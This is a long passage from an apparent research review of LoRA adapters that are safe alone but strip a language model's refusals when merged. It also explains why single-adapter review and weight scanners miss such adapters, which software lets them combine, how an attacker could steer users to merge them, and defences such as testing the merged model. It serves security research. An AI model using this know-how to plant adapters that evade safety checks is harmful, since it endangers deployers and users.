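*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared the directions for 11 categories of refusal. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that all the categories share a core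 of refusal features and each also has features of its own. Removing one direction left other components of refusal in place.

These results suggest another way that safe adapters could become unsafe together. Suppose a model has two refusal components, either of which is enough to make it refuse, and each adapter disables a different one. The strength of the strongest remaining component is 1 with no adapter, 1 with either adapter alone and 0 with both. The contrast is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so the mechanism behaves like a product, and the model stops refusing only when both components are disabled. With only one adapter loaded, a jailbreak that bypassed the remaining component would reveal that adapter's effect. Adapters from different colluding sets would also remove refusals together whenever they disabled different components. Researchers have found multiple components of refusal, but nobody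 has shown that colluding adapters each disable different ones.

The damage that fine-tuning does to refusal has no fixed location in a model. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six safety-trained models on up to a hundred harmful examples, then looked for the layer at which restoring the original model's internal state would bring refusal back. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was about layer 15 of 32. They then repeated the training with the first 18 layers frozen, so only the later ones could change. The model refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests, down from 92 to 96 percent before training, and the layer at which refusal could be restored moved to 27 or 28. Two adapters could therefore plausibly weaken refusal in different parts of a model.

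Their results also fit the idea of a threshold. A simple classifier, trained on the original models' internal states to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, could still rank the two kinds fairly well after the damage. But with its original cutoff, it was right at most 60 percent of the time in 49 of 72 tests. Much of the information had survived, but the scores had moved past the cutoff. The models themselves may not use this cutoff. Versions of the models without safety training separated the prompts almost as well, so the surviving information probably comes from the original training on text and doesn't show that refusal is nearly intact.

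Layers may also interact. When Lee and colleagues restored the original internal state at the right layer, the later layers did not remove refusal, even though the harmful training had changed them too. They note that those later changes might still do harm when combined with damage in earlier layers. Their experiment used a single harmful fine-tune, but it shows that part of a harmful weight change can be harmless without the rest.

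Researchers disagree about whether refusal occupies a separate part of the model. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained LoRA adapters to strengthen refusal and found that the changes lay in a few directions largely at right angles to the model's main ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the training cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 40.1 to 7.8 percent, while the MMLU score fell by only about one point. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* argues against a cleanly separate region for safety. Either way, the small drop in MMLU fits with the near-normal scores of Ding's merged models.

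### Mismatched partners and unequal weights

The strongest evidence for a product is that *LoRango*'s mismatched pairs almost never activated when merged, which is very hard to explain if each adapter simply uses up part of a shared margin. But *LoRango*'s adapters were designed so that their effects multiply, so their success shows that the mechanism is possible in an image generator, not that Ding's adapters use it. The formula for the interaction is also an approximation for one path through a layer, and *LoRango* reports results for finished images, not for the size of the contrast inside the model.

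Ding's control merges also count against the simplest threshold account. The coding adapter raised the ASR of Llama3-8B on its own, presumably by lowering the refusal margin on many requests. If the style adapter had lowered the same margins further, adding it should have noticeably increased the number of harmful answers, but it added almost none. A threshold account could still explain this if the two adapters weaken different components of refusal or affect different requests, but then there would no longer be one margin that all adapters share.

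Li and colleagues' results for whole models are mixed. The Mistral pair gave a little over half as many harmful answers when averaged 90 to 10 as when averaged equally. In a threshold account where both parts contribute equally, the split shouldn't matter. If the effect instead depends on the product of the two shares, that product falls to 36 percent of its maximum, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But Li and colleagues chose the two alterations so that an equal average would produce a particular change known to weaken refusal. An uneven average produces a different change, which could explain the fall without a product. Both altered Llama 2 models were also visibly less safe alone, as expected if much of the damage added up.

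Nobody has tested the product account on colluding adapters in a language model. The threshold account has been tested only indirectly, by Ding's loss landscape, which partly fits it. Ding has not published stress tests of single adapters, merges between different colluding sets, or measurements of refusal margins, so the pair could work by accumulation, multiplication or a mixture of the two. A mixture is quite plausible, since a product inside the model would still have to push the refusal margin below zero before the model answered. Measuring that margin on the same requests with neither adapter, with each one alone and with both would show how much of the effect comes from their interaction.

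## What checking one adapter at a time can show

When a reviewer approves adapters separately and a user then merges them, the belief that the merged model is safe depends on the following argument:

- The review catches any adapter that is unsafe alone.
- Every adapter in the combination passed the review, so every one is safe alone.
- If every adapter is safe alone, the combination is safe.
- Therefore the combination is safe.

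Checking adapters one at a time can't show that a combination is safe, because adapters that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Real reviews also do miss some unsafe adapters, such as one with a backdoor whose trigger the tester doesn't know. But colluding adapters would pass even a perfect review of each adapter, because each one is safe alone.

The interaction contrast shows what the review leaves out. Rearranged, its formula for two adapters reads

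y(both) = y(first alone) + y(second alone) − y(neither) + contrast

Reviewing adapters one at a time can measure every term on the right-hand side except the contrast. For Ding's pair in Llama3-8B, those terms sum to −3.1 percent, and the contrast adds 63.6 points. Larger sets leave more combinations unmeasured. Counting the base model alone, the review covers four of the eight possible combinations for three adapters and five of the sixteen for four adapters.

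Parts that are safe alone are not always safe together, but they usually are if nobody designed them to fail together. For example, the unaltered language models that Li and colleagues merged were about as safe together as apart. An attacker, however, can build and publish adapters that are safe alone but unsafe when combined.

### What hubs and fine-tuning services check

Ding writes that hosting platforms inspect individual adapters for harmful behaviour, unusual weights and poor performance before making them available. The scans documented by Hugging Face, which runs a site where people share models, are much narrower. Its *Malware Scanning* describes running the antivirus program ClamAV on every file each time someone uploads a change. Hugging Face also uses TruffleHog to look for passwords and access keys, and picklescan to look for malicious code in pickle files, which store data but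 can also run a program on the computer that opens them.

Outside security companies add their own scans. VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results now appear beside files on the hub. The announcement lists hidden backdoors among the threats to shared models, but the specialised tools it mentions look for risky code and unsafe ways of loading a file. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes a JFrog tool that detects "malicious behavior in machine learning models" by examining any code stored in the model file rather than the model's answers. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes tracing what saved code could do when it runs.

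A colluding adapter can be a file of ordinary numbers with no code, so a malware scanner would correctly find no malware in it. The same is true of an openly harmful adapter. None of these scans sends the model a request, with one adapter or several, so an attacker wouldn't need to split the harm between two adapters to get past them. Splitting it would help only against users, companies or hubs that also test the model's behaviour.

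Some companies that fine-tune models for customers test how those models behave. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Before training, the service screens the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if too many replies are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds. Microsoft uses LoRA for the training, so the service is in effect testing one adapter on one base model.

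OpenAI says in *Safety checks* that it checks all fine-tuned models, but it gives less detail about how. Fewer developers will have access to that check because OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, according to *Supervised fine-tuning*. Developers who use open-weight models instead have to arrange any such tests themselves.

Neither company mentions combinations of adapters in these documents, but they may not need to. The customer supplies training examples and receives a finished model, so the service tests the same model the customer will use. The test's conclusion depends on the false premise only if someone adds another adapter afterward.

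### Tests of behaviour and usefulness

Even if a hub ran refusal tests on every adapter, it would be testing colluding adapters one at a time, when they are harmless. Sending more requests wouldn't reveal the collusion. A reviewer who sends 300 harmful requests and gets 300 refusals can be about 95 percent confident that the true attack success rate (ASR) on such requests is below 1 percent. With 3,000 requests, all refused, the limit falls to 0.1 percent. But both limits apply only to the model with that one adapter. The reviewer hasn't tested the merged model, which could still answer most of the same requests.

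*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a fine-tuned model may look harmless under evaluation and become dangerous only under conditions known to the attacker. A tester can try different phrases in case one of them is the trigger, but no list of ordinary requests will trigger the behavior if it depends on a second adapter that isn't loaded.

Small differences in safety scores are also hard to interpret, because the random seed alone can shift them, as Fraser and colleagues found. Commercial tests can be inconsistent too. *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that a model failed the company's safety evaluation although an earlier model with the same data and settings had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to fix the problem. A reviewer who set the limit strictly enough to catch very small rises in harmful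 answers would therefore reject many legitimate adapters, and would still accept colluding adapters that show no rise.

A usefulness test can expose an attack that, like TrojanMerge, damages the model's other abilities. Ding's adapters did not damage those abilities, and they improved the model's predictions on their advertised subjects, so they would do well on such a test.

### Weight scans on colluding adapters

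A weight scan looks for suspicious patterns in an adapter's weights without running the model. In principle, it could detect a colluding adapter even if the adapter behaves safely on its own. Ding tried two existing methods.

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues published Safe LoRA in 2024 as a way to repair adapters. It measures how closely an adapter's changes align with the difference between a model's weights with and without safety training. Ding tested these alignment scores as a detector, comparing the colluding adapters with one harmless adapter and one openly harmful adapter. The harmless adapter scored highest and the harmful one lowest. The colluding adapters mostly scored in between, but the gap was too small to separate them reliably.

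Ding suggests that the directions Safe LoRA associates with safety also reflect the ability to follow instructions coherently, which a useful adapter preserves. Alternatively, the scores may be poor at detecting any kind of harm on this model. The experiment has only one harmless and one harmful adapter for comparison, so it can't show how much the scores of ordinary adapters vary.

Even an accurate score for each adapter might not predict the score of their sum. Suppose the safety direction is [1 0], and the score is the length of a change along that direction divided by its total length, ignoring the sign:

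```
First adapter    [  3  4 ]    score 3/5 = 0.6
Second adapter   [ -3  4 ]    score 3/5 = 0.6
Both             [  0  8 ]    score 0/8 = 0
```

The parts along the safety direction cancel, and the other parts add up. Real adapters change millions of numbers, and nobody has shown that Ding's adapters work this way. The example shows only that the merge can score poorly even when each adapter has a decent score alone.

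The other method was PEFTGuard, a classifier that Sun, Cong and colleagues published in 2025. It is trained on the weights of adapters labelled benign or backdoored, then predicts the label of a new one. Ding tested it on the two colluding adapters for Llama3-8B, and it consistently labelled both benign. PEFTGuard's training collection, PADBench, contained nothing similar to colluding adapters.

The result shows that the published PEFTGuard scanner doesn't catch this pair of adapters, but it is weak evidence about weight scans in general, because classifiers often fail on kinds of examples that weren't in their training data. A fairer test would be to retrain PEFTGuard on many colluding and ordinary adapters, then try it on colluding adapters made by someone else. If it still failed, that would support Ding's suggestion that the weights of colluding adapters look statistically like those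 of ordinary ones.

### Adapter scanners published in 2026

Three studies from 2026 report strong results in detecting bad adapters or the prompts that activate them. None tested colluding adapters, and some of their findings suggest that the methods would not work on them.

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) is the study closest to a general scan for harmful training. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and summarised each one's weight changes by their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. One summary is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates, while three equal values give 3. Paul also compared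 each adapter's main directions with those of healthy adapters.

The healthy adapters were trained on good replies. Others were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred of two replies more likely, but with the preferences reversed. Paul measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad adapter gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A classifier using these summaries separated healthy from altered adapters with an AUC of 1.00, but its test set had only 11 adapters.

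Across 24 adapters, the suspicion score also had a correlation of 0.72 with the ASR. Models whose harmlessness preferences Paul had reversed answered an average of 26.6 percent of a list of harmful requests, compared with 11.2 percent for the healthy group. A colluding adapter tested alone, however, would show no such rise in harmful answers for the score to predict.

Paul then tested a classifier trained on DPO adapters on adapters made by writing a chosen direction straight into the weights. The AUC was 0.00, because the classifier scored every one of them as healthier than every DPO adapter. These new adapters also made the model produce broken text, so an ordinary test would have caught them. Still, Paul concludes that a scanner trained on DPO adapters is reliable only for DPO adapters. Ding did not use DPO, so these results give no reason to expect such a scanner to recognise colluding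 adapters.

The other two studies examine backdoors activated by a trigger in the input. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that classify prompts as attacks or harmless messages, and hid a backdoor in most of them. One of Lelle's detectors puts about 40 different phrases in front of known attacks and records how often each phrase makes the adapter classify them as harmless. It correctly separated all 34 adapters into clean and backdoored when some phrases resembled the trigger, but its AUC fell to about 0.92 without such phrases. When a different trigger was made mostly of common English words and the list had no similar phrases, one of the detector's two measures failed to distinguish clean adapters from backdoored ones.

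To apply this detector to collusion, a reviewer would have to try partner adapters instead of phrases. The same weakness would probably be worse here, because *LoRango*'s mismatched pairs almost never activated. A collection of trial partners might therefore need to include the exact partner, not just a similar one.

Lelle's other detector is a weight scan that measures how much the size of an adapter's changes varies from one matrix to the next. It was perfect on the small model used in most of the study. On Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the base models on which Ding's adapters removed refusals, the AUC fell to 0.65, and the random seed affected the measure more than the backdoor did. Thresholds also failed to transfer between ranks. A threshold set at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A reviewer can read the rank from an adapter's settings file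 and correct for this, but only with clean examples at each rank. The main experiment had only four clean examples.

Lelle found that a backdoor's traces were concentrated in the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately after attention. Ding's adapters change only attention weights, so a scan that depended on those traces would have nothing to examine.

LoRAScan works while the model is running. Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*, measure the output of an adapter's factor A for each word in the prompt. Their score for one place in the network is

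s = M · log(1 + M/m)

where M is the largest output for any word and m is the average over all the words. If M is 4 and m is 1, the score is 4 × log 5, or about 6.4. If every word produces an output of 4, it is only 4 × log 2, or about 2.8. The score is therefore highest when a few words produce unusually strong outputs, which is the effect that trigger words tend to have.

Before use, LoRAScan processes 40 ordinary prompts and picks the 5 percent of places where the score varies least. It then rejects any later prompt whose average score in those places is far above normal. In tests on 75 backdoored adapters across five models, it rejected 98.49 percent of prompts with a trigger and let through 96.59 percent of clean ones.

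Harmful requests to a model with colluding adapters contain no trigger words, so LoRAScan would probably let them through. Obidov and Guo's results support this, since the DeepSeek models they tested answered 24.7 percent of harmful requests even without a trigger, and LoRAScan left that figure unchanged. They say this is intended, because the tool is meant to stop backdoors, not to correct weak refusal. LoRAScan could in principle watch several loaded adapters at once, but they tested it with only one at a time.

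| Method | What it examines | What it is meant to find | Result on colluding adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA scores, used by Ding | Direction of weight changes | Changes that work against safety training | Scores overlapped with those of the comparison adapters |
| PEFTGuard, used by Ding | Adapter weights | Backdoored adapters | Labelled both benign |
| Spectral classifier, Paul | Singular values and main directions | Adapters trained towards a bad objective | Not tried |
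| Phrase testing, Lelle | Replies to prompts with added phrases | Adapters with an input trigger | Not tried |
| Weight spread, Lelle | Size of changes in each matrix | Adapters with an input trigger | Not tried |
| LoRAScan, Obidov and Guo | Adapter activity for each prompt | Prompts that contain a trigger | Not tried |

### Counting the combinations

The obvious remedy is to test combinations as well as single adapters. Ding argues that a hub can't do this because there are too many. With N adapters, there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs and N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 triples:

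| Adapters | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 166,616,670,000 |

Suppose a refusal test takes one minute on one machine. Testing 10,000 adapters separately would take about a week. Testing all pairs would take 95 years on one machine, or 35 days on a thousand machines. Testing all triples would take a thousand machines about 317 years.

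Ding calls exhaustive testing of a 10,000-adapter hub intractable because it has 2^10,000 possible subsets. That count exaggerates the practical problem, since almost nobody merges hundreds of adapters. Testing pairs is more realistic, and a large company could afford to test every pair in a hub this size once.

But real hubs are larger. Lelle puts the number of LoRA adapters on public hubs such as Hugging Face in the hundreds of thousands. If any two of 300,000 adapters could be combined, there would be about 45 billion pairs, and the thousand machines would take roughly 86 years to check them.

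The true number of pairs is lower, because two adapters normally have to fit the same base model to be merged. If 10,000 adapters were divided equally among ten base models, a hub would have 4,995,000 pairs to test, about a tenth of the full number. But a pair might be safe at one set of merging weights and unsafe at another, so a thorough test would need several runs for each pair.

The work would also never finish. Cisco reports that Hugging Face adds a new model every seven seconds on average, or about 12,000 a day, though only some of these are adapters. If 100 new adapters arrived in a day for a base model that already had 10,000, there would be just over a million new pairs to test, which would take the thousand machines about 17 hours.

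Testing a random sample of pairs takes less computation, but a hub that tested a million of the 49,995,000 pairs would have only about a 2 percent chance of including a single planted pair. But attackers have to persuade users to load the right adapters together, perhaps by recommending them as a set, and a hub that noticed the recommendation could test that set first.

Someone who runs a merged model has far less to test than a hub does. A user who has chosen two adapters needs to test only one merged model, at the weights they intend to use. A company that lets its customers switch on any selection from ten approved adapters would have 1,023 combinations to test, or 55 if it allowed no more than two at a time, including the single adapters. With 20 approved adapters, it would have 1,048,575 combinations, or 210 with the same limit. The number of possible combinations is therefore a good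 reason not to rely on hubs for this check, but the person or company that deploys the model is still responsible for it.

### A possible warning sign

One feature of Ding's adapters might help a hub decide which ones to examine first. In Llama3-8B, each adapter alone strengthened refusal, and the two judges agree on the direction of the change:

| Llama3-8B on HarmBench | ASR by the HarmBench classifier | ASR by LlamaGuard 3 |
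|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| Style adapter | 0.9% | 16.0% |
| Mathematics adapter | 1.6% | 21.6% |

There is no obvious reason why an adapter for Shakespearean style would make a model stricter about harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has the opposite effect, as with Ding's coding adapter. Another possible clue is that with either adapter, the model gave short stock apologies that differed from its usual refusals.

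The pattern is less clear in the other models. As measured by the HarmBench classifier, the mathematics adapter lowered the ASR in all three models, but the style adapter raised it slightly in Gemma2-2B and hardly changed it in Qwen2.5-7B. Adapters from honest developers can also strengthen refusal. Guo and colleagues saw a small improvement after brief LoRA training on harmless data, and a careful developer may add safety examples on purpose. A hub that rejected every adapter that strengthens refusal would penalise some of its most responsible contributors.

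Nobody has tested extra refusal as a sign of collusion, and other colluding adapters might not show it. A simple first test would be to measure how often non-colluding adapters for the same base model lower the attack success rate as much as the colluding ones do. If few do, a hub could select the unusually strict adapters for trial merges with little extra work.

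## When an attack of this kind could work in practice

In Ding's experiments, the right adapters were already loaded into the right model. An attacker who wanted the same result on someone else's computer would depend on choices that other people make. Ding assumes that the attacker can upload adapters to a public hub but can't change the hub's scans, the base model or the user's software. The attack then needs:

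- an open-weight base model for which the attacker can train adapters
- a victim who uses the adapters with that base model or a close relative of it
- the whole set of adapters active on the same request
- merging weights near those the attacker planned for
- no test of the merged model before people use it

An attacker can easily arrange the right base model. Getting the whole set active at once is much harder, at least with language models.

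### The base model

Anyone can download the weights of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that Ding used. The usual software for loading an adapter is Hugging Face's Transformers library. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the library reads the base model's name from a settings file supplied with the adapter, then automatically loads that model and attaches the adapter. The attacker writes this file, so a user who follows the normal steps gets the base model the attacker intended.

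Many people run a compressed copy of the base model, which stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits to save memory, and others attach adapters to their own fine-tuned version. In either case, the base model could fail to match the one the adapters were made for. Ding reports no tests of either. The adapter pairs in *LoRango* still worked on a related image model, and an effect as large as Ding's would probably persist after small changes to the base weights, but nobody has shown this for a language model.

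### Software for language models

A server can hold many adapters without ever combining them. Suppose it receives one request, x1, for the first adapter of a colluding pair and another, x2, for the second. It computes

```
First request:    W0·x1 + D1·x1
Second request:   W0·x2 + D2·x2
```

Neither line contains both D1 and D2, so the pair does no harm even though both adapters are in the server's memory.

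Several popular servers apply only one adapter to each prompt. In vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, a request names an adapter in place of a model. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* also describes adapters that switch on automatically when a prompt contains sound or images. If two would apply to the same prompt, the server applies neither, because "we only allow one LoRA per prompt". SGLang takes a list of prompts with one adapter name for each. In NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, the guide for its Dynamo server, the request has a single field for the adapter's name. A developer can get around the limit by merging adapters into one file beforehand, but has to do so deliberately.

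Programs that run on a developer's own machine are more flexible, but they don't usually combine adapters by default, so a developer could have both adapters of a colluding pair and never run them together. According to Hugging Face's *Mixed adapter types*, a developer who loads two adapters must name both to activate them, or only the first will work. In Transformers, choosing one adapter disables the others, although a separate command turns on every attached adapter. Ludwig's *Multi-Adapter PEFT* loads a coding adapter and a chat adapter, then switches from one to the other.

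LoRAX, a server from the company Predibase, also makes combining adapters easy, because it can merge several for a single request. Predibase's *Merging Adapters* suggests mixing an adapter that understands mathematics with one that gives clear explanations, which is close to Ding's pairing of mathematics with a writing style. The stated aim is to let people ask questions without knowing which adapters will be used, so they could not notice a suspicious combination. Because each request can specify its own merge, an operator who has tested every adapter separately may still serve combinations that nobody has tested.

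The program llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, also accepts several adapters at once. Debian's manual page for its server, *llama-server*, lists an option that takes adapter files separated by commas. By default, the server applies each adapter at a strength of 1, the setting at which Ding's pair removed refusals.

| Software | Can two adapters act on one request? |
|---|---|
| vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA Dynamo | Not by the usual route; a developer can merge them first |
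| Transformers and PEFT | Yes, if the developer activates or merges both |
| LoRAX | Yes, if the request asks for a merge |
| llama.cpp | Yes, if the operator lists both files |

Even users who want to combine adapters sometimes can't. *Correct way to load multiple LoRA adapters for inference*, a forum post, describes two attempts to combine a pair of adapters for text classification. Both produced errors because adapters can include a fully trained copy of a layer, and the software couldn't use two copies at once. This limitation would not prevent an attack with Ding's adapters, because they change only attention weights.

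### Image generators

People who generate images combine adapters more casually. Hugging Face's *Merge LoRAs* recommends using several together as a "fun and creative" way to blend styles, and *LoRango* describes the practice as common. The colluding pairs in *LoRango* are ordinary files that standard software can load at fixed strengths, so the attacker doesn't need users to do anything unusual.

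Combining adapters often gives disappointing results even without an attacker. *LoRACLR* (Simsar, 2025) calls combining several image adapters "a significant challenge", partly because current methods have trouble preserving the quality of each one. People using image models who expect odd results may blame an unwanted change on ordinary interference between adapters, but they can at least see the change and remove the adapter they suspect. The operator of a language model may never type a harmful request, in which case they won't notice the loss of refusals until somebody else finds it.

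Manuals show what users can do, but not how many do it. Lelle gives no source for the figure of hundreds of thousands of shared adapters, which counts individual adapters rather than combinations. The share of language-model users who merge strangers' adapters is probably the most important unknown in judging this threat.

### Merging weights

Ding tested the pair at full strength, with both merging weights set to 1. Ding infers from the map of losses around that point that small changes to these weights would preserve the effect, but gives no attack success rates at other settings.

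Hugging Face's *Model merging* recommends starting with a weight of 1.0 for each adapter, which would suit the attacker. But one of its examples merges three adapters at weights of 2.0, 0.3 and 0.7, so a colluding adapter in the second position would have less than a third of its intended strength. The same example keeps only 20 percent of each adapter's changes and deletes the rest. In the whole-model experiments by Li and colleagues, deleting the same share left one of the three altered pairs mostly safe and another still very harmful.

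LoRAX's default could weaken an attack more. Predibase describes it as a weighted average of "each of the parameters", with equal weights unless the user changes them. If the server averages the finished corrections, each of two adapters has half its intended strength. If it averages the factors A and B separately, the merged correction, leaving out the constant α/r, is

(B1 + B2)/2 · (A1 + A2)/2 = ¼ · (B1·A1 + B2·A2 + B1·A2 + B2·A1)

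Each adapter's own correction then has only a quarter of its strength, and the result also includes the two cross terms. Ding's results are for the plain sum and don't show what this mixture would do. The attacker could recommend suitable weights along with the adapters, but a user who kept the default weights might happen to avoid the attack.

### The chance of a complete set

Hardly anyone would pick a colluding pair from a large hub by chance, so the attacker has to steer people toward it. Ding suggests that an attacker could present the adapters as a set of complementary tools, or recommend in the model card (the page that describes a file on a hub) that people use them together.

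Recommending the other adapters in a model card can greatly increase the share of users who install the whole set. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 percent of a group of users install the first adapter. If they choose each further adapter independently, also with a probability of 20 percent, each addition divides the share with the whole set by five. If half of them add each further adapter because the model card recommends it, the share only halves each time.

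| Adapters in the set | Whole set, independent choices | Whole set, with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.5% |

In this example, an attacker who splits the harm between two adapters loses half the potential victims even with a persuasive model card, and some of the rest will use the adapters one at a time.

### Easier attacks

An attacker may have little reason to use colluding adapters, because a single backdoored adapter requires only one download and works without a partner. One of Lelle's backdoored prompt filters accepted every attack in the test set when a certain phrase preceded it, yet classified about 95 percent of ordinary test prompts correctly.

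The need for an input trigger may not be much of an obstacle either. In Lelle's scenario, the attacker can't alter other people's prompts, but the filter protects an application that accepts messages from outside, so the attacker can send one containing the phrase. The same would work on a public chatbot. For image generators, *LoRango* compares its matched pairs with MasqLoRA, an attack that uses a single adapter and a trigger in the prompt. On SDXL, MasqLoRA succeeded 90.3 percent of the time and the matched pairs 98.7 percent. The comparison is rough because the two attacks have different triggers, but the gain from using two adapters looks modest.

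An attacker may not need to hide anything. Lelle writes that users often deploy an adapter after only a quick check. One openly harmful adapter could be enough to get past such a user or a malware scan.

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals directly. Qi and colleagues did this by training on a hundred harmful examples. So a person who wants harmful answers from a small open model has no reason to upload colluding adapters to a hub and wait for someone to merge them.

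### Who is harmed

This last objection is correct about people who want to misuse their own copy of a model. But the attack harms the company or person who deploys the merged model, and the people who then use it, because they believe someone has checked it.

Suppose a company builds a homework helper for schools from a mathematics adapter and an adapter for a friendly writing style. It tests the model with each adapter separately, finds that it refuses harmful requests, and merges the adapters. If they collude, any pupil who asks a dangerous question in plain words may get an answer. The pupils never chose to use a model without refusals, and the school wouldn't find this acceptable just because other unsafe models exist online.

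A backdoor can't fully replace colluding adapters, because it works only when a prompt contains the trigger. An attacker who wants private access to someone else's system would prefer a backdoor, but one who wants to embarrass the company or harm its users would do better with colluding adapters. Colluding adapters are more likely to be discovered, though, since any user could report a harmful answer.

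The failure would be more serious in a model that is more capable than the small ones Ding tested, or in one with access to private documents. It would also be more serious where a company promises customers that every component has passed a safety review, because the attack exploits that promise.

A typical attacker today therefore probably has easier options. That could change if hubs and companies began to test the behaviour of every adapter. Such tests would stop openly harmful adapters and some backdoors, which would make colluding adapters more attractive to attackers.

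### Closed models

Ding's attack doesn't carry over directly to closed models that developers customise through a fine-tuning service. The attacker needs the base model's weights to train the adapters, and these services keep the weights private. Customers also get no adapter file to share. Even if an attacker managed to train two colluding adapters through such a service, other customers would have no ordinary way to load them together.

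A closed model could also be vulnerable if its provider let customers upload adapters, or combined a customer's adapter with one from its own collection, because a review of each adapter would miss their combined effect. The attacker would still have to design adapters for weights they couldn't see, unless the closed model was a fine-tuned version of an open one. A company that sells access to a private version of Llama and adds public adapters to it is in much the same position as any other user of open weights, even though its customers regard the model as closed.

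A server running an open model with vLLM can fetch an adapter from Hugging Face when a request names one, if the operator enables that feature. vLLM's documentation describes remote downloads as insecure and unsuitable for production. The feature would let a stranger's adapter into a running system, but vLLM would still apply only one adapter at a time. If a server both fetched adapters on demand and merged them, an attacker who could send requests could combine the colluding adapters without any help from a victim.

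### Recognising a real case

Ding's unpublished adapters and *LoRango*'s pairs were built by researchers. They show what an attacker could do, but they are not evidence that anyone has done it to a real user.

A real case would be hard to recognise. The operator would see a customised model answering requests it should refuse, and would naturally assume that ordinary fine-tuning had weakened its safety training. To establish collusion, an investigator would need the original adapter files, the merging weights and the exact base model, and would have to test each adapter alone and then the whole set together. An operator who had merged the adapters into the model's weights might not have kept the separate files, and the attacker could have deleted them from the hub.

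A database of malicious files normally lists each file by itself, but neither adapter would be harmful alone, so a useful entry would have to name the combination. Reports could therefore undercount real cases, though the size of the undercount can't be estimated without knowing how often people merge adapters from the same source.

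## Checking and protecting the combination

Whoever deploys a merged model knows which adapters it contains, so the most direct defence is to test that model before anyone uses it. Other defences repair the weights, steer the model while it runs, filter its replies or limit which adapters people can merge. Ding calls for defences that account for risky interactions between adapters but didn't try any on the merged models, so most of the evidence below comes from single bad adapters.

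### Testing the merged model

Ding's main experiment already has the right layout for a safety test. An operator could adapt it as follows:

1. Fix the exact configuration: the version of the base model, the adapter files, the merging method and the weights.
2. Send the same plainly worded harmful requests to the base model, to the base model with each adapter alone, and to the exact combination.
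3. Score every reply with two judges, such as the HarmBench classifier and LlamaGuard 3.
4. Send harmless requests as well, to check that the merged model still works and has not become too cautious.
5. Repeat the test whenever an adapter, a merging weight or the base model changes.

The two judges need separate limits because LlamaGuard 3 flags far more replies than the HarmBench classifier. With Ding's pair in Llama3-8B, the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench rose by 54.9 points under the HarmBench classifier and by 64.0 points under LlamaGuard 3. Either rise would justify rejecting the merge.

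Operators should decide whether to deploy a combination based on how it behaves, not on whether the adapters interact. A model that answers 40 percent of harmful requests is unsafe even if two ordinary adapters each contributed half of that effect. If the combination is unsafe, the operator can use the single-adapter results to choose a response. An adapter that is unsafe alone can be replaced. If neither is unsafe alone, the operator should block the pair and report it as possible collusion.

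An operator with many combinations should look at the worst one as well as the average. If 189 pairs have an ASR of 3 percent and one has an ASR of 60 percent, the average is only 3.3 percent. Tang and colleagues recommend checking the worst case for merging in general, along with human review before deployment.

A company with 20 approved adapters can test every pair and triple in under a day on one machine, at one minute per test. The 190 pairs take just over three hours and the 1,140 triples take 19 hours. Each new adapter adds 20 pairs and 190 triples, which take three and a half hours to test. Fixing the merging weights keeps testing times this short. If each adapter could have any of three weights, every pair would have nine versions and every triple would have 27, so the triples alone would take about three weeks.

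A quick first test can reduce the work further, because the effect Ding found is so large. The operator could send 30 requests to each combination and run the full test only if at least seven replies are harmful. This first test would miss a merged model with an ASR of 60.5 percent less than once in 100,000 tries. A model with the base model's ASR of 5.6 percent would trigger the full test about once in 900 tries. Ordinary damage would cause more false alarms, and a model with an ASR of 16 percent, like Ding's coding adapter, would trigger the full test about one time in five. However, 30 requests could easily miss a pair that removed refusal on only one subject.

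This is the only defence with direct evidence on colluding adapters in language models. Ding effectively ran it when taking measurements, and the failure was obvious in all three models. It does not cover jailbreaks or backdoors with an input trigger, which need separate tests.

### Testing in groups

A hub can't test every pair of adapters separately, but it could merge several at once and test the result. A pool of six contains 15 pairs. If the merged model still refuses harmful requests, the hub could clear all 15 in one test, provided that a colluding pair would still remove refusals when merged with the other four adapters.

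The saving is real but limited. To cover every pair among 10,000 adapters, a hub needs at least

49,995,000 / 15 = 3,333,000 pools

even if no pair ever appears in two pools. At one minute each, a thousand machines would finish in 2.3 days, compared with 35 days for separate pairs. Covering all the triples would take at least 8.3 billion pools, because each pool of six contains only 20.

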